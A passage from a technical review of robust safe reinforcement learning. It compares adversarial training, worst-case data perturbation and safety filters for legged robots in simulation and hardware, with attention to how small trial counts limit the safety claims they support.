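A variant that averages the reward over the three simulators but still takes the worst cost had an excess of 0.12 with D4PG. It tended to perform worse than R3C when the changes were large.

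### Why the multiplier stays above zero

In the thigh-length task, the ordinary constrained agent's multiplier quickly settled at zero, but R3C's did not, even though R3C met its constraint limit in the nominal simulator.

The two agents update their multipliers from different costs. Suppose the limit is 0.10, the agent's cost in the nominal simulator is 0.06, and the critic's worst-case estimate is 0.13. An ordinary multiplier falls because 0.06 is below the limit, but R3C's rises because 0.13 is above it, even though every recorded episode looks safe.

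The worst-case estimate can be high because the policy would break the limit with a shorter thigh, but it can also be too high for two reasons. First, the critic picks the worst simulator again at each step, as if the thigh could change length while the robot walks. Second, the program runs each changed simulator for only one step at a time, from states that the agent reached with a normal thigh. The agent never experiences a full episode with a short thigh, so it has no data to correct a wrong estimate of how such an episode would continue.

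A positive multiplier keeps pushing the agent to be safer than the nominal simulator requires, which leaves a margin for other thigh lengths. In this task, R3C also met its limit on a test value it had not seen in training. Its constraint cost ended well below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign that the robust versions may be too conservative.

### A learned adversary against its alternatives

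R3C requires the designer to know which parameter might be wrong. Two later studies by partly overlapping teams, *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023), tested methods that don't require this knowledge. Both included an adversarially trained agent for comparison.

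The adversary uses random replacement in 5% or 10% of steps and learns to raise the cost. It makes one update for every ten of the agent's, whereas the convergence theorems for two-player training support updating the adversary more often than the agent. These results may therefore understate what an adversary can achieve.

Both new methods leave the training episodes undisturbed and alter the recorded data afterwards. If the robot moved from state $s$ to $s'$, the program pretends that it moved to:

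$$\tilde s'=s+(s'-s)(1+\delta)$$

Each state variable has its own $\delta$. If the braking cart slows from 2.0 to 1.6 m/s in one step, a $\delta$ of −0.02 for speed changes the new speed to 1.608 m/s, as if the brake were 2% weaker. A variable that did not change during the step stays the same whatever $\delta$ is, so the perturbation cannot imitate a sideways push on a cart moving straight ahead.

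Optimal Transport Perturbations (OTP) trains one network to choose the $\delta$ that most lowers the expected reward and another to choose the $\delta$ that most raises the expected cost. It limits the typical size of $\delta$ to 2%. These networks are also adversaries, but they alter the critics' training data, not the robot. Queeney and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal choices of $\delta$ give the exact worst case over an uncertainty set, which contains all dynamics that can be reached by moving the probability of each next state a limited distance.

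For each recorded step, Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty (RAMU) draws five random values of $\delta$, which range from −20% to 20% for each variable. It ranks the five outcomes from worst to best and averages them with weights of about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. This is more cautious than a plain average but less cautious than using only the worst outcome.

The studies also tested two versions of domain randomisation. One varied the same parameter as the tests, over the middle half of the test range. The other varied a different parameter, either the pole's mass or the ground's friction.

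All methods learned the same five tasks, in which a cart swung up a pole and a two-legged and a four-legged robot each walked and ran. The budget was 100 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000. The tests changed the pole's length by up to 25%, the two-legged robot's torso length by up to two-thirds, and the density of the four-legged robot's torso by up to half. The adversary was absent from the tests. The table gives the share of trained policies within budget, counted over all tasks and test values, with average reward and cost relative to ordinary constrained training:

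| Training method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomisation, right parameter | 76% | **1.14** | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary, 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Adversary, 10% of actions | **88%** | 0.95 | **0.28** |

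In training, the adversary had corrupted actions but never changed the robot's body, so this test used a new kind of disturbance. Adversarial training still protected the budget better than domain randomisation over the right parameter. A likely reason is that an agent whose actions can go wrong at any moment learns to keep a distance from the limit, and this margin also helps against other errors. Domain randomisation optimises the average, so it leaves less margin. Randomising the wrong parameter was hardly better than training without disturbances.

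Doubling the adversary's share of the actions raised the rate of safe policies from 82% to 88% but, as usual, lowered the reward by about a tenth. OTP was about as safe as training against the stronger adversary (the difference is not statistically significant), and its reward was clearly higher.

Results differed between tasks in ways the averages don't show. Training against the stronger adversary brought the four-legged robots' cost close to zero, while OTP kept more policies within budget in the other three tasks. Training against the adversary did poorly on the cart with the pole.

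The choice of tasks may have understated how much reward an agent must give up to be robust. The experimenters looked for the strictest safety setting at which an ordinary constrained agent could still earn as much reward as an unconstrained one. No setting achieved this for the two running tasks, so they took the one with the smallest loss of reward. Safety and reward therefore conflicted only mildly in the nominal simulator. With a tighter constraint, keeping the same margin would probably reduce reward more.

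All the agents in the table were trained with CRPO, which improves the reward while the agent is within budget and reduces the cost otherwise. Queeney and colleagues repeated the experiment for two of the methods, ordinary training and OTP, using a Lagrange multiplier instead. With the multiplier, 62% of policies from ordinary training and 92% from OTP were within budget. But the agents were safe less often during training, 85% and 91% of the time compared with 97% and 98% under CRPO, because the multiplier reacts slowly to violations. They did not combine the multiplier with the action adversary, so the experiment does not show how well that combination stays within budget when the robot's body changes.

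### Tests with random disturbances

Comparing such results across papers is difficult because each uses its own tasks and disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this with a shared benchmark of more than 60 tasks. An experimenter can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment, at random or with an adversary, at any point in training or testing.

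The benchmark's nine safety tasks for constrained agents support disturbed states, actions and rewards, but the published list includes no changes to their dynamics. Gu and colleagues tested two constrained methods, CRPO and a later variant called PCRPO, on a two-legged walker, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to the actions or the cost signal. CRPO's performance degraded quickly. PCRPO performed better than CRPO under noise, and better with noise than without it. But the same noise was present during training, so the experiment measures how well the methods learn under noise, not how they handle an unseen disturbance.

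In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) changed the dynamics by adding random noise to gravity. Their constraint limits the highest cost in an episode instead of the total. Their algorithm, RP-CRL, adds a safety allowance to its critics' estimates and, at each update, works on whichever of the reward or the constraint is further from its target.

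In the first task, a cart balanced a pole. Leaving the central region incurred a cost equal to the distance from the centre, and ending the episode early added 10. The cost limit was 2. The agent trained with gravity disturbed at a noise level of 0.5, and its peak cost was zero when tested at 2.0. However, an agent trained with the same objective under normal gravity also stayed below the limit. The comparison method, which used a multiplier, exceeded the limit in the test, but it had already done so in training without any noise. The result therefore supports the objective more than it supports disturbing gravity during training.

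The second task was a half-cheetah with a limit on joint torque. RP-CRL kept its peak cost below the limit and earned the most reward, but the test was milder than the training, with a noise level of 1.5 instead of 2.0. The cost also depended only on the torque the agent commanded, so an agent that never commands too much torque satisfies the constraint under any gravity.

An agent's own random behaviour may also create a safety margin. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) studied entropy regularisation, a common technique that rewards an agent for acting less predictably. An agent that has to act somewhat randomly cannot safely stay at the edge of a plank, where one wrong step is fatal, so it prefers states from which many actions are safe. They found that this made constraint satisfaction more robust to action noise without using an adversary. This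 finding does not establish whether the margin is large enough for a changed body or a slow motor.

| Study | Disturbance in training | Disturbance in testing | Violation measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mankowitz and colleagues | Worst of three values of one parameter | Other values of the same parameter | Average excess cost per step | 0.10, compared with 0.18–0.19 for ordinary constrained training |
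| Queeney and colleagues, adversary | 5% or 10% of actions replaced to raise the cost | Changed pole length, torso length or torso density | Share of policies within budget | 82% or 88%, compared with 51% |
| Queeney and colleagues, OTP | Worst-case changes to recorded data | Same | Same | 87%, compared with 51% |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, cart and pole | Gravity noise of 0.5 | Gravity noise of 2.0 | Highest cost in an episode | 0, with a limit of 2 |
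| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, half-cheetah | Gravity noise of 2.0 | Gravity noise of 1.5 | Same | Below the limit of 0.1 |
| Gu and colleagues | Noise in actions or cost signal | Same noise | Safety cost | CRPO degraded, PCRPO coped better |

The action adversary is the only learned opponent in this table that acts in the simulator during training. No test used an adversary trained against the finished agent, so combined or well-timed changes could be much more harmful than those tested.

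### Failures that averages hide

An average excess of 0.10 in the R3C experiments could mean that every test value pushed the agent slightly over its limit, or that four out of five values caused no excess and the fifth caused an excess of 0.5. An engineer would respond to these cases differently, perhaps by tightening the limit slightly in the first and banning certain operating conditions in the second.

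Queeney and colleagues count the policies within budget, which avoids this problem but still relies on an average over episodes. They ran each policy ten times per test value. If a robot had no unsafe steps in nine episodes and was unsafe throughout the tenth, its average cost would be exactly 100, and the policy would count as safe.

The probabilistic constraints that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe would catch this failure. They limit how often the total cost of an episode may exceed a threshold $\eta$:

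$$\Pr\left(\sum_t c_t>\eta\right)\le\epsilon$$

With $\eta=100$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, a policy that fails in one episode out of ten would not pass.

A limit on peak cost can also hide failures if it applies to the expected peak, even though it seems stricter. In an example from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a machine can either run at each step, which earns 8 at a cost of 0.5, or shut down for good, which earns 4 at no cost. The limit on the expected peak cost is 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy shuts down with probability 0.2 at each step and earns 25.7. Its expected peak cost is $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, which meets the limit, but in 80% of episodes the actual peak is 0.5, which exceeds it.

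They use this example to prove that peak-cost constraints can have a duality gap even when the dynamics are certain. The Lagrange multiplier method gives a value of 64.8 instead of 25.7, and at the corresponding multiplier the agent's best choice is either to run forever or shut down immediately. The printed proof has a sign error that makes the multiplier −152, although multipliers cannot be negative. Correcting the sign makes it 152 and leaves the gap unchanged.

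Averaging over training runs can also hide failures, as it did for JointSAC on the upright hopper. Reporting the share of failed episodes for each trained policy would expose a single bad run, but this requires far more than ten episodes per policy and disturbance. If a policy completes ten episodes without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 26%.

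## What have tests on real robots shown?

A hardware test exposes a policy to every mismatch between the simulator and the robot at once. But such tests are slow and can damage the robot, so researchers usually run tens of trials instead of thousands, and a person often applies the disturbance. Most tests have used four-legged robots and counted falls.

### Playing out the next three seconds

Before it lets an action through, the ISAACS filter calculates every position that the allowed disturbances could lead to, which makes it cautious. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaced this calculation with a single simulated contest.

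About 3.5 times a second, their program simulates the next three seconds. The simulated robot begins with the action its task policy proposes, then follows a learned safety policy while a learned adversary pushes its torso. If the simulated robot reaches a stable, low stance without falling, the real robot continues its task. Otherwise, the safety policy takes control.

If the simulator is accurate, a simulated fall proves that at least one allowed push would topple the robot unless the filter intervened immediately. A simulated success doesn't prove that the robot can withstand every allowed push, because the adversary may have missed a more harmful one.

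Training took place only on flat ground, where the adversary could push any point on the torso in any direction with up to 50 N of force. A fall was defined as any part of the robot other than a foot touching the ground. The method has no cost budget or Lagrange multiplier because it is meant to prevent every fall.

Nguyen and colleagues tested two four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. A person tugged on a rope tied to the walking robot's torso, and a force meter on the rope measured the pull. The S40 also had to cross a 15° slope and two foam mounds, 5 cm and 15 cm high. The table shows how many of ten runs ended without a fall. The critic filter steps in when a learned safety value drops too low, and does not simulate a contest.

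| Test | Gameplay filter | Critic filter | Walking policy alone | Factory controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S40, tugs | 7 | 4 | 0 | – |
| S40, uneven ground | 10 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Go2, tugs | 8 | – | 0 | 7 |

With the gameplay filter, the S40 withstood 53 of 56 tugs. The three tugs that made it fall all exceeded the filter's training limit of 50 N, the weakest at 52.7 N. The critic filter failed at a tug of only 40 N.

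The Go2 test shows that the gameplay filter made a weak walking policy safer, but it does not show that the filter is safer than a good commercial controller. The walking policy that fell in all ten runs was a simple hand-built one, and the average peak force in those runs was only 33 N. The robot's factory controller did almost as well as the filter, and both were safe in all five runs in which the tugs stayed within 50 N.

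Uneven ground was a new kind of disturbance, because the adversary had only pushed the torso. The filter's ten safe crossings are the best evidence in the study that training against pushes can protect against other kinds of disturbance. However, the filtered robot was slower, taking 41 seconds on average to reach the goal, while the walking policy alone took 16 seconds when it succeeded.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the strongest pull each policy could withstand on the S40. Depending on the direction, the adversarially trained safety policy withstood 100 to 150 N, and one trained with random disturbances withstood 43 to 72 N. A controller that only held a low crouch did better than both, at 140 to 174 N. The learned policy is probably most useful for getting a walking robot into such a stance without falling.

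The training objective also mattered. Safety policies trained with ISAACS only to avoid falling made the real robot overreact and flip over before anyone pulled the rope. Policies that also had to reach a stable stance did not cause this problem.

### How much ten runs can prove

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

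$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Runs without a failure | Exact upper bound | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The S40's ten safe crossings don't rule out a fall rate of one in four. The tug test had three falls in ten runs, so the upper bound on the fall rate is 61%.

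Ten runs can still reveal a large difference between two policies. If the gameplay filter made no difference, a gap as large as ten safe crossings against five would occur only about 3% of the time. Eight safe runs against seven, as on the Go2, could easily be chance.

Showing that a robot falls less than once in a thousand crossings would take about 3,000 crossings without a fall. At 41 seconds each, that is 34 hours of walking, which is a lot of work but possible. A single fall would raise the requirement to about 4,700 crossings.

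Ten runs on the same floor, with the same person holding the rope, may not be independent. The rule also bounds only the average failure rate under the tested conditions, not the rate under the worst allowed disturbance.

These two rates can differ greatly. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues froze the finished gameplay filter and trained a new adversary to defeat it. Under random disturbances, the robot avoided falling in 84% to 89% of 1,000 games. Against the new adversary, with the same 50 N limit and starting states, it avoided falling in only 3%. A person tugging a rope has not trained against the filter, so the hardware tests were probably much closer to the random disturbances. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone in a system where failure would be catastrophic.

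### Stronger tugs, unknown obstacles and a jump

Wang and colleagues tested MAGICS on the Go2, again using pushes of up to 50 N in training. A critic filter determined when the learned safety policy took over. A person tugged the robot from different directions for 25 seconds, with forces peaking above 120 N, and it did not fall. A robot trained with ISAACS for the same number of steps fell at a lower peak force.

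The comparison is weak because Wang and colleagues show one force recording for each policy and don't report the number of runs. Peak force is also a poor way to rank controllers. With the gameplay filter, the same model of robot withstood a 215 N tug but fell under a 104 N one, so a tug's direction and timing can matter more than its strength.

Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, designed a filter to help robots avoid obstacles that were not in their simulator. They tested it on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. The filter models the robot only by its position and heading, which change with the commanded speed and turning rate. It treats everything this model leaves out, such as slipping feet, as a disturbance that always acts in the most harmful way.

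Lin and colleagues include the adversary in a reachability calculation rather than training it as a second policy. They run the calculation for many obstacle arrangements and disturbance bounds, then train a network to predict the safety value from the laser scan and the current disturbance bound. While the value is positive, the robot follows its usual controller. When the value reaches zero, the filter replaces the controller's command with the closest one that keeps the robot safe.

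Their filter also sets the adversary's strength while the robot is moving, by comparing recent commands with the motion that followed. If the robot's real speed has differed from the commanded speed by up to 0.2 m/s, the filter must allow for the robot getting up to 0.2 m closer to a wall each second than its commands imply, so it keeps a larger distance. On firm ground, the two speeds differ less and the robot can pass through narrower gaps. But an estimate based on recent motion can't account in advance for a sudden change, such as a step from carpet onto ice.

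Lin and colleagues report that the Go1 avoided collisions in narrow corridors, on rough ground, around moving obstacles and even when a person deliberately steered it towards obstacles. The same filter worked with several learned and hand-designed controllers without retraining, so the safety probably came from the filter rather than any one policy. The filter enforces a limit at every moment instead of keeping expected cost within a budget.

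A filter can also keep a robot safe without helping it complete its task. In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a Go2 robot jump across a 25 cm gap using a task policy that only knew how to walk forward. An ordinary safety filter isn't designed to help with the jump, so they trained one safety value for staying safe on the far side and another for getting there safely, each against an adversary that could push the torso with up to 30 N. The filter changes the walking commands so that a safe crossing remains possible, and the robot crouches, jumps and lands.

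In 1,000 simulated episodes with adversarial pushes, the robot crossed the gap and landed safely in 86.9% of episodes with the new filter. With a filter designed only to avoid failure, the robot was about as safe but crossed the gap in 0.8% of episodes. A third filter was designed to get the robot safely to the far side, but not to keep it safe there. It succeeded in 63.3% of episodes, and many of its failures came during or after landing.

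Oh and colleagues show one successful jump on the real robot, with no comparison policy and no mention of added pushes. This shows that the learned behaviour can transfer to hardware, but it provides almost no evidence about reliability, since one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. Even in simulation, the robot failed in 13% of episodes.

### A humanoid without a filter

When a filter runs on the robot, a hardware test can't easily separate the filter's contribution from that of the trained policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a humanoid against an adversary that chose when to act, then tested a real Unitree G1 without the adversary or a filter. Any gain in those tests therefore had to come from the policy itself.

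The weight on this adversary's penalty for attacking resembles a Lagrange multiplier, except that it limits the attacks rather than the robot's unsafe events. Simulations showed why the adversary should be selective. A robot under constant attack became too cautious, and when the attacks were strong, it performed worse on undisturbed ground than a robot trained with random disturbances. When the penalty was too high, the adversary attacked too rarely for the robot to learn anything from it. Among weights from 0.001 to 10, about 0.1 worked best.

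On the real robot, Zhang and colleagues compared the policy with one trained by domain randomisation, which drew its disturbances from the same range. Each policy attempted each type of terrain 20 times:

| Terrain | Domain randomisation: successes | Selective adversary: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 | 18 |
| Stairs | 9 | 17 |
| Gravel | 14 | 18 |
| Sand | 14 | 18 |
| Grass | 16 | 19 |
| **Total** | **64 of 100** | **90 of 100** |

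This is the strongest hardware evidence that a learned adversary can produce a better policy than random disturbances. The total difference is far too large to be chance, and it is also statistically significant for slopes and stairs alone. It is not significant for gravel, sand or grass alone, but their combined results clearly favour the adversary.

The robot improved most on slopes and stairs, the two terrains in the table that the researchers had also used in simulation. Loose and soft ground differed more from the simulation. The adversary could falsify the measured terrain height and weaken the joints, but it couldn't make the ground give way. The other policy sometimes fell at thin ridges between two surfaces, which the laser scanner could hardly detect. A robot that has learned to cope with false height readings should do better there.

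In another test, the robot had to copy a 48-second dance. The policy trained with random disturbances lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished. Zhang and colleagues plot only one performance by each policy.

These success rates don't show whether the robot stayed within a limit on joint loads or hard contacts. The failure rate is also high for a safety claim. With 18 successes in 20 attempts, the robot could fail on up to 28% of slopes.

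### Trials with a cost budget

Wu and colleagues ran the only one of these trials that included agents with a cost budget. The table compares it with the others.

| Study and robot | Training adversary | Physical test | Counted as failure | Filter on the robot | Cost budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, S40 and Go2 | Pushes of up to 50 N | Tugs of up to 215 N, uneven ground | Falls | Yes | No |
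| Wang and colleagues, Go2 | Pushes of up to 50 N | Tugs of over 120 N | Falls | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues, Go1 | Calculated worst-case motion errors | Corridors, rough ground, moving obstacles | Collisions | Yes | No |
| Oh and colleagues, Go2 | Pushes of up to 30 N | Jump over a gap | Tilting too far, low body or hard contact | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, G1 | Selective attacks on sensors and joints | Five terrains, a dance | Not completing the task | No | No |
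| Wu and colleagues, Go2, own method | Rival robot | Human opponent | Falls, collisions, leaving the field | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues, Go2, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO | Rival robot | Human opponent | Falls, collisions, leaving the field | No | Yes |

Safety to Competence (S2C) has two stages. A robot first learns a safety filter with MAGICS, training against a rival that tries to make it fail. It then learns to play while the filter is on, and learns to choose moves that the filter will not have to correct. The filter stays on when the real robot plays.

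In the hardware game, an attacker had to reach a line before time ran out and a defender had to stop it. A Go2 played both roles against a person, whose tactics it had not met in training. Each of five methods played ten rounds per role. Early termination ends a training episode at the first violation, and the penalty method subtracts from the reward for each one. The table shows the number of rounds without a safety violation and the number that the robot completed successfully:

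| Training method | Attacking: safe | Attacking: successful | Defending: safe | Defending: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Early termination | 6 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

S2C was safe in 17 of 20 rounds and PPO-Lagrangian in 8, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Early termination was safe in 14, too close to S2C's result to tell the two apart with so few rounds. Safety rates need to be reported with a measure of success, because a robot can be safe without doing its task. CPO defended safely ten times, but according to Wu and colleagues, the robot walked across the field without challenging the attacker and never stopped the person.

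The person played harder against some methods than others. When the robot attacked, the person's peak speed averaged 2.14 m/s against S2C and 0.74 m/s against PPO-Lagrangian. This makes the comparison less controlled, but it can't explain PPO-Lagrangian's poor record, since the person moved more slowly against it.

PPO-Lagrangian also did worse on hardware than in simulation. It was safe in 68% of simulated games of this type and in 40% of the real rounds, while S2C's rate fell from 88% to 85%. The opponents were different and 20 rounds is a small sample, so the robot's physics alone may not explain the drop. PPO-Lagrangian's simulated rate also had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across its five training runs.

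On the real robot, only S2C used a filter, so the trial can't separate the effect of the filter from that of better training. The simulated version of the game gives a partial answer. Adding the filter to already trained PPO-Lagrangian agents raised their safety from 68% to 76% but lowered their win rate from 63% to 50%, while S2C won 78% of its games. Adding a filter after training therefore improves safety, but the filter works much better if the policy has trained with it.

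Of these trials, the one with PPO-Lagrangian comes closest to a hardware test of an agent trained together with an adversary and a Lagrange multiplier. The agent and its rival learned together, and the multiplier enforced a budget for safety violations. But the rival was another robot trying to win a game, with no disturbance bound and no control over the forces on the agent's body, the agent's physical parameters or its actions. None of the trials combined a multiplier with an adversary that had such control within a bound, so PPO-Lagrangian's poor results against a person do not show how well an agent trained that way would keep to its budget on a real robot.
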